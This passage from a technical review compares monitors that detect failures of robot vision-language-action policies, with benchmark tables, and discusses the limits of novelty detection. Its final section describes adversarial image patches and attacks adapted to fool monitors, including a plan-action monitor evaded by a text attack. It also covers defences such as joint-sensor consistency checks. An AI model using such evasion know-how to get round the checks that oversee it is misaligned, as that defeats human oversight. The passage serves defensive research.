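| RND on observations | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Plan entropy | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (RND and entropy) | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The cluster-centre score gave the earliest warnings because it flagged most episodes, including 76% of the successful ones. On a chair-pushing task, it raised alarms at the very start and had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.96 for FIPER. But on a block-stacking task it was the most accurate monitor, at 0.75 compared with 0.73 for FIPER. The team chose each monitor's averaging window and threshold type by its results on these tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

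FIPER flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successful episodes. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, it flagged every failure but also 95% of successful episodes. These results used a simple threshold with no conformal guarantee. A conformal band reduced the false-alarm rate to 16%, but the detection rate fell to 72% and the average warning time rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

In June 2026, Seligmann and colleagues presented VLA-FAIL, which raises an alarm if a VLA's features have a large Mahalanobis distance from the training data or if consecutive plans are inconsistent. It checks consistency by comparing a single plan with the overlapping part of the previous one. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a small discrepancy matters more during slow, precise movements.

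The team tested two VLAs on six real tasks (about 80 episodes for each policy) and on the simulated LIBERO-plus tasks. The main comparison did not include kNN. Each cell in the table shows two LIBERO-plus averages, the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) and the measure that penalises late and false alarms (lower is better).

| Monitor | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.20 |
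| Plan consistency | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.96 / 0.27 |
| VLA-FAIL (either signal) | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.18 |
| Plan entropy | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.20 |
| STAC | 0.45 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.31 |

STAC separated X-VLA's failures from its successes almost perfectly but did worst of all the monitors with π0.5, so a monitor's good results with one VLA are weak evidence that it will work with another. With X-VLA, Mahalanobis distance was less accurate than plan consistency but did better on the measure that includes timing. Mahalanobis distance tended to work well when the robot kept repeating a failing action, while plan consistency worked well when the robot moved jerkily. Both can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

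None of the three comparisons included plain kNN. Summarising a database as 64 cluster centres or a single Gaussian discards much of its detail, and when O'Mahoney and Havoutis tested kNN on image features, it predicted failure better than variation between plans did. The poor results for cluster centres are therefore weak evidence against kNN.

### Storing failures as well as successes

If engineers have recordings of failures, they can store those embeddings in a second database. *SAFE* uses this variant for its kNN baseline, with the score

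s(e) = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures)

where d is the average distance to the k nearest embeddings in each database. A high score means that the observation looks more like past failures than past successes.

Subtracting a frame's distance to past failures from its distance to past successes can prevent false alarms on new tasks. Suppose a normal frame from a familiar task is at distance 1 from the successes and 3 from the failures, for a score of −2. In a new kitchen, both distances might be 5 larger. The distance to the successes alone would rise from 1 to 6 and probably cause a false alarm, but the score would still be 6 − 8 = −2.

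The same cancellation can hide a new kind of failure. Engineers can guard against this by also checking the plain distance to successes and raising an alarm if either score is too high. If each threshold allows 2.5% false alarms, the combined rate stays at or below 5% under nominal conditions. However, the plain distance would again cause false alarms on new tasks.

Stored failures help most when different failures have similar embeddings. SAFE plotted the features of a VLA called π0-FAST in two dimensions and found that failures from ten simulated tasks gathered in one region. It linked this to the robot's main way of failing, which was to move its arm unstably into odd positions. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters instead, because the robot tended to freeze or shake in particular positions. On a real arm with 13 varied tasks, the plot showed no clear separation between failures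 and successes.

Failures also differ between policies. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 often repeats unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST tends to swing its arm too far, and OpenVLA frequently stops moving. A database of one VLA's failures may therefore be of little use for another, even if the same image encoder embeds images from both.

A general-purpose encoder may not group failures together. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) plotted DINOv2 features from OpenVLA's episodes and found that the features clustered mainly by how the task looked, with failures close to successes. They then trained a network on top of DINOv2 using successful and failed episodes, and its features brought late-stage failures from different tasks closer together.

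### Classifiers and databases given the same failures

*SAFE* fairly tests what a classifier adds, because it gave the stored-embedding scores, RND and logpZO the same failures as the classifier. For RND and logpZO, the team trained one model on successes and another on failures, then subtracted one model's score from the other's. The simulated tests used 50 episodes per task for each of three VLAs on ten LIBERO tasks, and 100 episodes per task on eight tasks from another simulator, SimplerEnv. The real tests used 30 successes and 30 failures per task on 13 tasks. One version of SAFE scores each frame separately and adds up the results. The other is an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier frames. The table gives the AUROC.

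| Score | Simulated, seen | Simulated, unseen | Real, seen | Real, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, cosine | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Cluster centres | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| SAFE, frame by frame | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

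On seen simulated tasks, kNN nearly matched the classifiers and did far better than cluster centres, which supports the suspicion that earlier comparisons understated what stored embeddings can do. On unseen simulated tasks, the frame-by-frame classifier led kNN by 0.04. Most of that lead came from SimplerEnv, where the classifier scored 0.85 and kNN scored 0.71, but SimplerEnv had only one unseen task per robot at a time. Across the three LIBERO settings, the classifier's average lead was less than 0.01, and kNN scored higher in one of them, 0.85 to 0.80. Every method did poorly on unseen real tasks.

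Episode length can distort this kind of test. A LIBERO episode ends when the robot succeeds and otherwise runs to a time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds could identify every failure. SAFE prevented this by cutting all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, its classifier predicted 40% of the failures after a single time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the score presumably reflected tasks or starting scenes on which π0-FAST often fails.

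In May 2026, Park and colleagues also gave failure data to the embedding-based scores, but kNN fell much further behind. The table gives balanced accuracy on seen and unseen tasks. VLABench is a set of simulated tasks, and the last two rows come from a real robot arm.

| Setting | kNN | SAFE, frame by frame | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
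| π0, LIBERO | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

One possible reason is that balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. A score can rank the episodes of each task fairly well and still have low balanced accuracy if the tasks need different thresholds. But the gaps are large, and all the methods had the same kind of labels, so the way Hide-and-Seek learns from them probably matters too. Hide-and-Seek also tended to raise alarms close to when the failure began. kNN came close to Hide-and-Seek only on the unseen VLABench tasks.

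Park and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a judge of OpenVLA's LIBERO episodes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. The general-purpose model had no training on this robot's failures, but it matched kNN, which averaged 0.70 across seen and unseen tasks. The scoring rule was also strict, because a single frame that the model classed as a failure counted against the whole episode. A stronger model might well be more accurate, but speed would remain a problem, since the judge took 2.3 seconds per step while Hide-and-Seek took 0.001.

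### Comparisons in which only some monitors had failure data

In October 2026, *Progress Probes P²* reported a test on 600 simulated episodes, 100 for each of six tasks, half of them failures. The progress monitor was trained on 300 other episodes, all successful. SAFE and a fine-tuned version of Robometer were also trained on 300 failures. The test included RND and logpZO, which measure novelty, but not kNN or any other stored-embedding score. For the unseen tasks, the researchers trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 combinations. The scores are AUROCs for whole episodes.

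| Monitor | Failures in training | All tasks | Unseen tasks | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| logpZO | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Plan entropy | 0 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| Progress probe | 0 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| SAFE, frame by frame | 300 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 300 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 300 | 0.92 | – | 550 |

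SAFE's small lead on all tasks may come from its extra data rather than a better design. RND and logpZO lost 0.21 and 0.27 on unseen tasks, and a kNN detector that stored only successes would probably lose accuracy for the same reason. RND and logpZO lost only about 0.09 each in *SAFE*'s simulated tests, where they also had a model of failures. The VLAs and tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that failure data help novelty scores stay accurate on new tasks.

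At a 5% false-alarm rate, the progress probe caught 64% of failures, compared with 77% for the frame-by-frame version of SAFE and 72% for the LSTM. On average, the probe raised its alarm 60% of the way through a failed episode, compared with 75% for the frame-by-frame version and 53% for the LSTM. The progress score also includes elapsed time, so it tends to rise in any episode that overruns. If failed episodes ran longer than successful ones, some of the probe's AUROC may reflect elapsed time alone.

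The real-robot results, from 120 episodes over six tasks, are less clear. The reported averages for all tasks put the progress probe ahead of logpZO, 0.78 to 0.69, but averaging the reported scores for each task puts logpZO ahead, 0.76 to 0.72. On unseen real tasks, the probe scored 0.81, logpZO 0.69, RND 0.61 and SAFE 0.60, so failure data gave SAFE no advantage there. On a coffee-bean pouring task, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it did not, which is hard to explain and suggests that 20 episodes per task are too few.

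Liu and colleagues found that training a monitor on failures can help it warn earlier without making it more accurate. Their monitor, ReAP, which learned from failures, scores the current image and predicts how the robot's planned actions will change the scene. FIPER or RND, which learned only from successes, had the highest balanced accuracy in three of four simulated settings. With OpenVLA, for example, FIPER reached 0.81 and ReAP 0.77. But ReAP warned earlier, with an average warning time of 0.33 compared with 0.81 for FIPER, counting each missed failure as 1. The main comparison did not include kNN.

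### Training, updates, explanations and new tasks

A kNN detector needs no training beyond running the encoder over nominal data, and fitting a Gaussian takes little more. For one real task, Seligmann and colleagues needed about an hour to extract the features and three minutes to compute the statistics. Training SAFE's network usually takes less than a minute, but collecting failures takes much longer, and the real-robot test required 390 failures. Monitors that check plan consistency need only successful runs to set the threshold. Methods that sample many plans also need no training, but they slow the robot down. Generating ten plans instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

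Stored embeddings are also the easiest to update, because engineers can add or delete them one at a time. With RND, logpZO or a classifier, they must retrain a network, which can change the scores of unrelated scenes. If they fine-tune the VLA, they must also refit SAFE and the progress probe. A vision-language model may need only a new prompt.

When a kNN detector raises an alarm, it can display the closest stored scene beside the current one, and an engineer can often see what has changed. If the database includes failures, the closest one may also suggest what is about to go wrong. RND and logpZO produce only a number. A progress estimate is easier to interpret because it shows that the robot has fallen behind, but it doesn't show why. A vision-language model can generate a written explanation, though it may be wrong, as GPT-4o's was for one of the traffic-light trucks.

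New tasks are the main weakness of detectors that store only successes, though this matters much less for a robot that repeats the same few tasks. Progress estimates have the best results on unseen tasks so far, but these results come from one team and one VLA. Engineers who prefer kNN can record successful episodes of each new task before they rely on the detector. Alternatively, they can store failures as well as successes and accept that the detector may miss new kinds of failure.

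## Harmless novelty and failures that look familiar

New tasks are not the only situations in which novelty is a poor guide to failure. There are four possible cases, illustrated here with a robot arm:

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | It lifts its usual mug from its usual white table. | It grips its usual pen lid correctly, but the lid slips. |
| Unfamiliar scene | It lifts the mug from a new black table. | It has only ever lifted mugs, and it drops a bowl. |

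A novelty score leads to the right decision for the mug on the white table and for the bowl. On the black table, the score correctly detects novelty, but the alarm stops a robot that would have succeeded. The scene with the pen lid is familiar and is scored that way, so no alarm goes off when the lid slips.

A better novelty detector would not remove these errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one by using the true labels of familiar and unfamiliar images, then counted how many of an image classifier's mistakes it would catch. They tried 54 combinations of classifier and unfamiliar data. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the classifier had no label for, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most cases, because they occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were only blurred, brightened or otherwise altered, the detector missed more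 mistakes and rejected many correct answers.

### Harmless changes that raise the score

Harmless changes in a scene's appearance can move its embedding far, as CLIP's false alarms on unfamiliar routes suggest. *SEVI* (2026) measured a similar effect in a real robot's USB task. Adding stray objects and varying the cable raised the Mahalanobis distance from about 1.2 to more than 8.5, even though the goal and the definition of safe behaviour stayed the same.

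Whether such a change is harmless depends on the control policy. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports percentage success rates on LIBERO-plus, the simulated tasks with added disturbances. EqC is the paper's method for generating a robot's actions, and the last column shows the VLA π0 adapted to use it.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0 with EqC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
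| Lighting | 8.1 | 79.6 | 84.6 |
| Background | 34.8 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Camera position | 0.8 | 15.8 | 61.7 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 6.6 | 39.0 |

With new lighting, π0 still succeeded about 80% of the time, while OpenVLA nearly always failed. A separate image encoder would give both policies the same novelty score for the same starting image, so no single threshold would suit both. The effect of novelty on performance can also change when engineers upgrade the policy. New camera positions made π0 fail most of the time, but π0 with EqC usually succeeded.

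Good behaviour can look novel too. A robot that has missed a grasp may need to back away, turn its wrist and try again, and its database may contain few such movements. An alarm that interrupts this recovery could make the robot fail when it might have succeeded. O'Mahoney and Havoutis acknowledge that a valid recovery can take a robot outside the range of its training data. They also found that observations became less familiar as episodes went on, even in successful ones, probably because final states vary more than initial ones.

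Römer and colleagues argue that robots often cope with one brief unfamiliar moment, but that errors are likely to build up when there are several in a row. FIPER therefore sums its novelty score over a short window. Like other kinds of smoothing, this can help with brief novelty but not with something unfamiliar that stays in view, such as the black table.

### Failures that leave the score low

Familiar objects in a misleading arrangement, such as a stop sign on a billboard, barely change an embedding that is roughly the sum of the objects in the scene. The best method in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* caught only 17% of the stop signs on billboards. Failures of grip or friction may hardly change the image. On the pen-lid task, kNN distance was close to chance for individual time steps, with an AUROC of 0.56.

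A single frame doesn't show timing either. If a robot reaches for a box on a moving belt half a second late, the image of its open gripper above the belt may closely match a stored one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a wider group of "task progression failures", in which a robot steadily takes actions that do not solve the task, such as wiping a part of the table that is already clean. Each movement is normal, and only the lack of progress shows that something is wrong. O'Mahoney and Havoutis noted the same weakness in their own score, since a robot could stay in familiar situations by lingering in the early stages of a task.

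More data may not solve this problem. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that used a VLA's internal features had AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.60 on a real robot. The researchers had few real episodes, so they drew equally small samples from their simulated episodes to see whether sample size explained the low scores. The median AUROC in simulation was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They concluded that the results differed because of how much of each failure the recordings captured.

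### Distance is not membership of a distribution

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from those in the training data, but OOD detection is supposed to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that the two results can differ for two reasons, and that a better distance formula cannot fully correct for either.

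One reason a detector can miss an unfamiliar object is that a network learns features useful for its training task, and these may not distinguish that object from familiar ones. In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

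To measure this problem in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has such labels, so they treated the classifier's remaining error as irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might do somewhat better. On a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, the error was still above 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, the encoder behind most patch-based detectors.

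The other reason is that the features may capture the relevant difference along with many irrelevant ones. The team used examples of the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful directions in the embedding space, which improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so an engineer can't know which directions to keep without knowing what the anomalies will be.

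Estimating the density of nominal data does not avoid the objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an embedding e comes from a different distribution are proportional to

p(e | different) / p(e | nominal)

A density score estimates only the denominator of this ratio. Sun and colleagues' proof that decisions based on kNN distance can be optimal depends on the assumption that the numerator is constant.

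Li and colleagues illustrate the point with one-dimensional data in which nominal values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using distance from the nominal mean as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86. This score rates −2 and +2 as equally novel, although values near −2 are nearly always nominal. Using the value itself raises the AUROC to 0.92, but choosing that score requires knowing in advance that unfamiliar values are higher.

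### What this means for a reliable robot

Both reasons apply to robots, and they probably help explain the missed pen-lid failures and the false alarms on new routes. But the experiment with dogs is an extreme case, because training on three classes does little to make a network learn other features. The DINOv2 result suggests that encoders with broad training do better.

A robot that could answer Li and colleagues' question perfectly would still be unreliable, because it would flag the black table and miss the slipping lid. Reliability depends on whether the robot can cope with the situation. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes defining it by whether engineers can rely on the model's predictions for a given input. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguished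 a shift in the data from the limits of a model's "domain of competence". They noted that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the distribution has not changed.

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that engineers cannot list everything that might make a robot fail, a point Sinha and colleagues make about robots' environments in general. Li and colleagues accept a version of it. They say the most natural remedy is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but this works only if the examples of that class resemble what the system will meet later. This is often unrealistic in autonomous driving, they say, because each unfamiliar situation is different. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) adds that detecting an unfamiliar input can be useful however robust the model is, for instance so that a person can step in.

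On this view, an alarm means that the robot has no record of success in similar conditions. This can justify caution, but it doesn't prove that there is danger. If stopping causes a loss of c, a failure causes a loss of L, and stopping would prevent the failure, then stopping is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above c/L. For example, if a stop wastes one minute and a failure wastes ten, the threshold is 10%. In the table above, π0 failed 5.8% of the time under the original conditions and 21.5% with a new background. Stopping would therefore be worthwhile with the new background, even though the robot usually succeeded there.

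This reply is convincing where failures do serious harm and stops cause little disruption. It is weaker for a robot that sees new backgrounds all day, and it doesn't help with failures in familiar scenes.

### Testing whether the task has become harder

Another approach is to measure the harm directly. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, count new conditions as OOD only if they raise the robot's expected cost. The cost of an episode is a number from 0 to 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. Their hypothesis test works as follows:

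1. Train the robot on many environments, using a method that also provides an upper bound B on its average cost in environments of that kind. The bound is the average cost in training plus a margin, which shrinks as the number of environments grows. It holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
2. Run the robot in n new environments and calculate its average cost, C.
3. If C is above B, calculate exp(−2n(C − B)²). This is an upper limit on the p-value, the probability of seeing an average cost at least this high if the new conditions were no harder than the old ones.
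4. Raise an alarm if the result is 0.05 or less.

For example, suppose B is 0.10 and the robot fails in 5 of 10 new environments. Then C − B is 0.4 and the result is exp(−3.2), or 0.04, so the test raises an alarm. If the robot fails in 4 of 10, the result is 0.17 and the test raises no alarm, even though the failure rate is four times the bound.

A second version of the test uses confidence intervals and has three possible outcomes: the conditions are harder, they are no harder, or the evidence is insufficient. Engineers set a limit, such as 5%, on the probability of each kind of wrong verdict. These limits are guaranteed only if the new environments are independent samples from the same conditions.

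The team trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, with a bound of 0.10, then gave it bowls. The test raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real robot. They also trained a drone to avoid obstacles using depth images. In one simulation, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's expected cost. Two standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets of environments, while the new test flagged 0.1%. The standard detectors measure a network's confidence in its output, so the experiment doesn't show how an embedding distance would have done.

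The test can also detect dangers that don't show in the depth images, such as wind. When the team blew air at the real drone with a fan, the drone flew closer to obstacles and performed worse. At full wind, about 5 metres per second, ten flights were enough to trigger an alarm. The test could not confirm from ten flights that narrower gaps between obstacles had made the task harder.

The main drawback is that the robot must complete several episodes, and perhaps fail in some of them, before the test can raise an alarm. This may be acceptable when a failure means a dropped mug, but not when it means a car crash. The test also applies to a set of episodes, so it cannot warn about a single frame. A robot could use both methods. An embedding alarm would make it cautious at first, and the cost test would later show whether the new conditions are harder.

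Farid and colleagues suggested predicting the cost instead of waiting to observe it, but these predictions can also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) tested a later detector by Farid and others that compares a vehicle's reward with the predicted range. The detector flagged every interaction, probably because the simulated drivers behaved differently from those in its training data. The paper proposes measuring regret, which is how much better the vehicle could have done with hindsight. The scenes identified by regret overlapped by only 35% with those that had the largest errors in predicting other drivers' movements, so large prediction errors often made little difference to the vehicle.

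### Making embeddings depend on the task

If irrelevant features cause false alarms, engineers can try to remove them from the embedding. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) describes a module that is added to a pretrained image encoder and learns which parts of the picture matter for the task. Its developers trained a real robot on 60 demonstrations without clutter, then placed up to seven distracting objects in the scene. The success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5% with the ordinary features, but only from 85% to 75% with the new ones. The experiment tested control, not monitoring, but a detector using the new features would probably raise fewer false alarms about clutter. It might also ignore a hand beside the mug, since the module would not have learned from the demonstrations that hands matter.

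Adding the task to the detector's input can expose failures that otherwise look familiar. *RC-NF* (2026) adds a task embedding to the input of a learned density score. In one test, the robot's movements were wrong for its current task. When the researchers made these movements familiar by adding three tasks to the training data, the detector's performance barely changed. Without the task embedding, its performance fell to about 0.6, and that of the FAIL-Detect system by Xu and colleagues fell to 0.5.

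*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) instead estimates progress from a VLA's features and treats stalled progress as a sign of trouble. This signal requires no examples of failure, and its AUROC for whole episodes was 0.91 on seen tasks and 0.85 on unseen ones. SAFE, which learns from failures, reached 0.92 on the unseen tasks. A new tablecloth should not affect the progress signal if the robot keeps working normally. However, the alarm may come late because progress has to stall first.

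A robot using EqC starts with a random movement and improves it step by step, guided by a learned score called the energy. EqC's monitor checks whether the energy rises during these steps as it did for the demonstrations. It doesn't measure how novel the scene is. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the original LIBERO tasks and all seven kinds of disturbance in LIBERO-plus, so many of the successful episodes took place in unfamiliar conditions. The monitor flagged 77.9% of failures and 8.5% of successes. These figures pool all the conditions, so they don't show whether the false alarms were concentrated in, for example, episodes with new lighting.

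### Finding these errors before deployment

Most tests of novelty detectors would not reveal these errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) observes that researchers usually say they want to catch a classifier's failures but test whether their method detects a change of dataset. The choice of test can affect which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, one called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of classification errors but had no such advantage in the novelty test. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

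Engineers can look for both kinds of error with separate test sets:

1. Fix the control policy, encoder, database and threshold. Record some ordinary successful episodes that played no part in choosing them.
2. Run the robot with visible changes. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) offers practical examples, such as moving objects by 5 to 15 centimetres, swapping a green plate for a blue one, replacing a carrot with a sausage, and changing a white table to a black one.
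3. Sort these episodes by outcome. The successes form the test set for harmless novelty, and the failures form the one for harmful novelty. A single change, such as the black table, may contribute to both.
4. Collect familiar-looking failures by repeating the task in its normal setting until the robot fails without any change to the scene. Zhang and colleagues recorded 25 successes and 25 failures of this kind on a block-stacking task. If such failures are too rare, engineers can cause them with a slippery lid, a weaker grip or a short delay.
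5. Mark the moment when each failure began.
6. Report the false-alarm rates for ordinary successes and for harmless novelty, and the detection rates for harmful novelty and for familiar-looking failures, as four separate numbers.

Combining the two detection rates can be misleading. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures in unfamiliar scenes and 10% of those in familiar ones. If 80 of 100 test failures come from unfamiliar scenes, the overall detection rate is 78%. If 20 of 100 failures in actual use come from unfamiliar scenes, the overall rate is 27%.

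*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) is a good model for the details. Its researchers recorded 20 failed episodes in simulation or 10 on a real robot for each type of failure, and 20 new successes for each task. Even 20 episodes is a small sample, because a detector that catches all 20 failures could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 86%.

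The surgical team counted a failure as detected only if an alarm came at or after its marked start, and reported earlier alarms separately. An early alarm may be a useful prediction or a false alarm that happened to come before a failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, between 29% and 38% of one monitor's alarms came before the failure began. Comparing the rate of early alarms with the alarm rate over the same part of successful episodes would help tell the two apart.

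The separate results also suggest different fixes. If harmless novelty causes most of the false alarms, engineers can add those successful episodes to the database or try an encoder that is less sensitive to appearance. If the detector misses failures that look familiar, lowering the threshold will mostly add false alarms, and the robot needs another signal, such as grip force or progress through the task.

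## Attacks, contaminated databases and changed sensors

A detector that does well on all four measures can still fail later if someone tampers with what the camera sees, wrong entries get into the database, or engineers replace the camera or the encoder. A short proof shows how much a neighbour score can change when its input changes.

### How far a score can move

Suppose a change to an image moves its embedding from e to e′. Let d(e) be the distance from e to its nearest stored embedding, e₍₁₎. By the triangle inequality, the direct path from e′ to e₍₁₎ is no longer than the path through e:

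‖e′ − e₍₁₎‖ ≤ ‖e′ − e‖ + ‖e − e₍₁₎‖

The entry nearest to e′ is at least as close as e₍₁₎, so d(e′) ≤ d(e) + ‖e′ − e‖. Swapping e and e′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so

|d(e′) − d(e)| ≤ ‖e′ − e‖

The score can therefore change by at most the distance the embedding moves. This also holds when the score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, because the k entries within rₖ(e) of e all lie within rₖ(e) + ‖e′ − e‖ of e′.

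The delivery drone's similarity threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of 0.45. The embedding of the empty landing pad has a similarity of 0.96 to its closest match, which is a distance of 0.28. The occupied pad's embedding has a similarity of 0.78, which is a distance of 0.66. An attacker would have to move the empty pad's embedding by at least 0.16 to cause a false alarm, and the occupied pad's by at least 0.22 to prevent a real one.

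Mahalanobis distance has a weaker bound. When an embedding moves, the score can change by at most the distance moved divided by the smallest standard deviation of the nominal embeddings in any direction. If that standard deviation is 0.01, moving an embedding by 0.1 in that direction can change the score by 10.

The proof does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the embedding. That distance depends on the encoder. Qi and Yang (2026) measured it for harmless changes in *RoboMP-DINOv2* by recolouring objects in a simulator and keeping everything else fixed. With a DINOv2 encoder fine-tuned for control, the embedding moved by an average of 16.8% of its length on one task and 1.7% on another. With an encoder that received outlines of the task objects and was trained on randomly recoloured objects, it moved by less than 0.2% on both tasks.

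### Attacks on the camera image

An attacker can search for the small changes that move an embedding furthest. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* tested this on nearest-neighbour detectors built on DINOv2. The tests used photographs of factory products, not data from robots or vehicles. The simulated attacker knew the encoder and the database, and could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The attack raised the anomaly scores of normal regions and lowered those of defects. The table gives the AUROC for three collections of photographs, with four reference images per product.

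| Photographs | No attack | Attack | Attack on defended detector | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Under attack, the detector usually gave normal products higher scores than defective ones.

The defence has two parts and leaves DINOv2 unchanged. The attack is fitted to the encoder's grid of 14-by-14-pixel patches, so the first part scores the original image and seven copies shifted by up to 7 pixels, then takes the median score at each location. The second part is a small network trained on the reference images to move disturbed embeddings back towards the clean ones. Under attack on MVTec-AD, the network alone reached an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.537 for the shifts alone. Combining the two gave a slightly lower AUROC than the network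 alone but located defects much better. Without an attack, the full defence lowered AUROC by at most 0.024. It also needs eight passes through the encoder per image, which could take up much of the time a robot has to process each one.

The alternative is to train the encoder to resist attacks. PatchGuard, an earlier method, does this with the full set of training images. Under attack, it reached 0.758 on VisA and 0.706 on MPDD, both better than the new defence, but only 0.683 on MVTec-AD.

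An attacker would probably need access to the robot's camera feed to change every pixel, so a printed patch in front of the camera is more practical. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested such patches on VLAs in the LIBERO simulator in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. The patches reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 53–78% to 10% or less. Sun and colleagues' kNN detector separated clean frames from attacked ones well, with an average AUROC of at least 0.94 for every kind of patch. It did worse when Wang and colleagues added a second, natural-looking robot arm to the picture, with an AUROC of 0.78 for OpenVLA and 0.71 for π0.

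These patches were designed to mislead the robot, but not to fool the detector. The good results therefore show that such patches tend to look unfamiliar, but not that kNN would withstand an attacker who also tries to keep the novelty score low, as the attacker in the factory tests did.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that uses the robot's joint sensors, which a printed patch cannot affect:

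1. From the joint angles and the camera's calibration, the software calculates which image patches should show the robot arm.
2. It compares each patch embedding with two Gaussians, one fitted to views of the arm and one to the background, to find where the encoder "sees" an arm.
3. It raises an alarm if the arm-like patches lie too far from where the arm should be.
4. It then hides the patches that contribute most to the mismatch from the encoder, a few at a time, until the mismatch falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit.

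This check had an average AUROC of at least 0.95 for every attack, including the extra arm. On a real robot, a patch reduced successes from 19 to 5 in 20 attempts. The defence detected all 20 attacks and restored 16 successes. When the team designed patches to evade the check, those that evaded it did little more harm than random noise. But the check can miss attacks that change how the robot perceives an object but leave its view of its own arm intact.

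Defences must be tested against attackers who know about them. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a monitor comparing a VLA's written plan with its actions had an AUROC of 0.996 against a simple text attack and 0.493 against one adapted to the monitor. *AD²* (2026) tested a trained attack detector on simulated drives in CARLA, but assumed that attackers did not know about it. Besides causing missed hazards, an attack could make an ordinary road look unfamiliar, so that a car slows down for no reason, as *HALO* (2025) points out.

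### Wrong entries in the database

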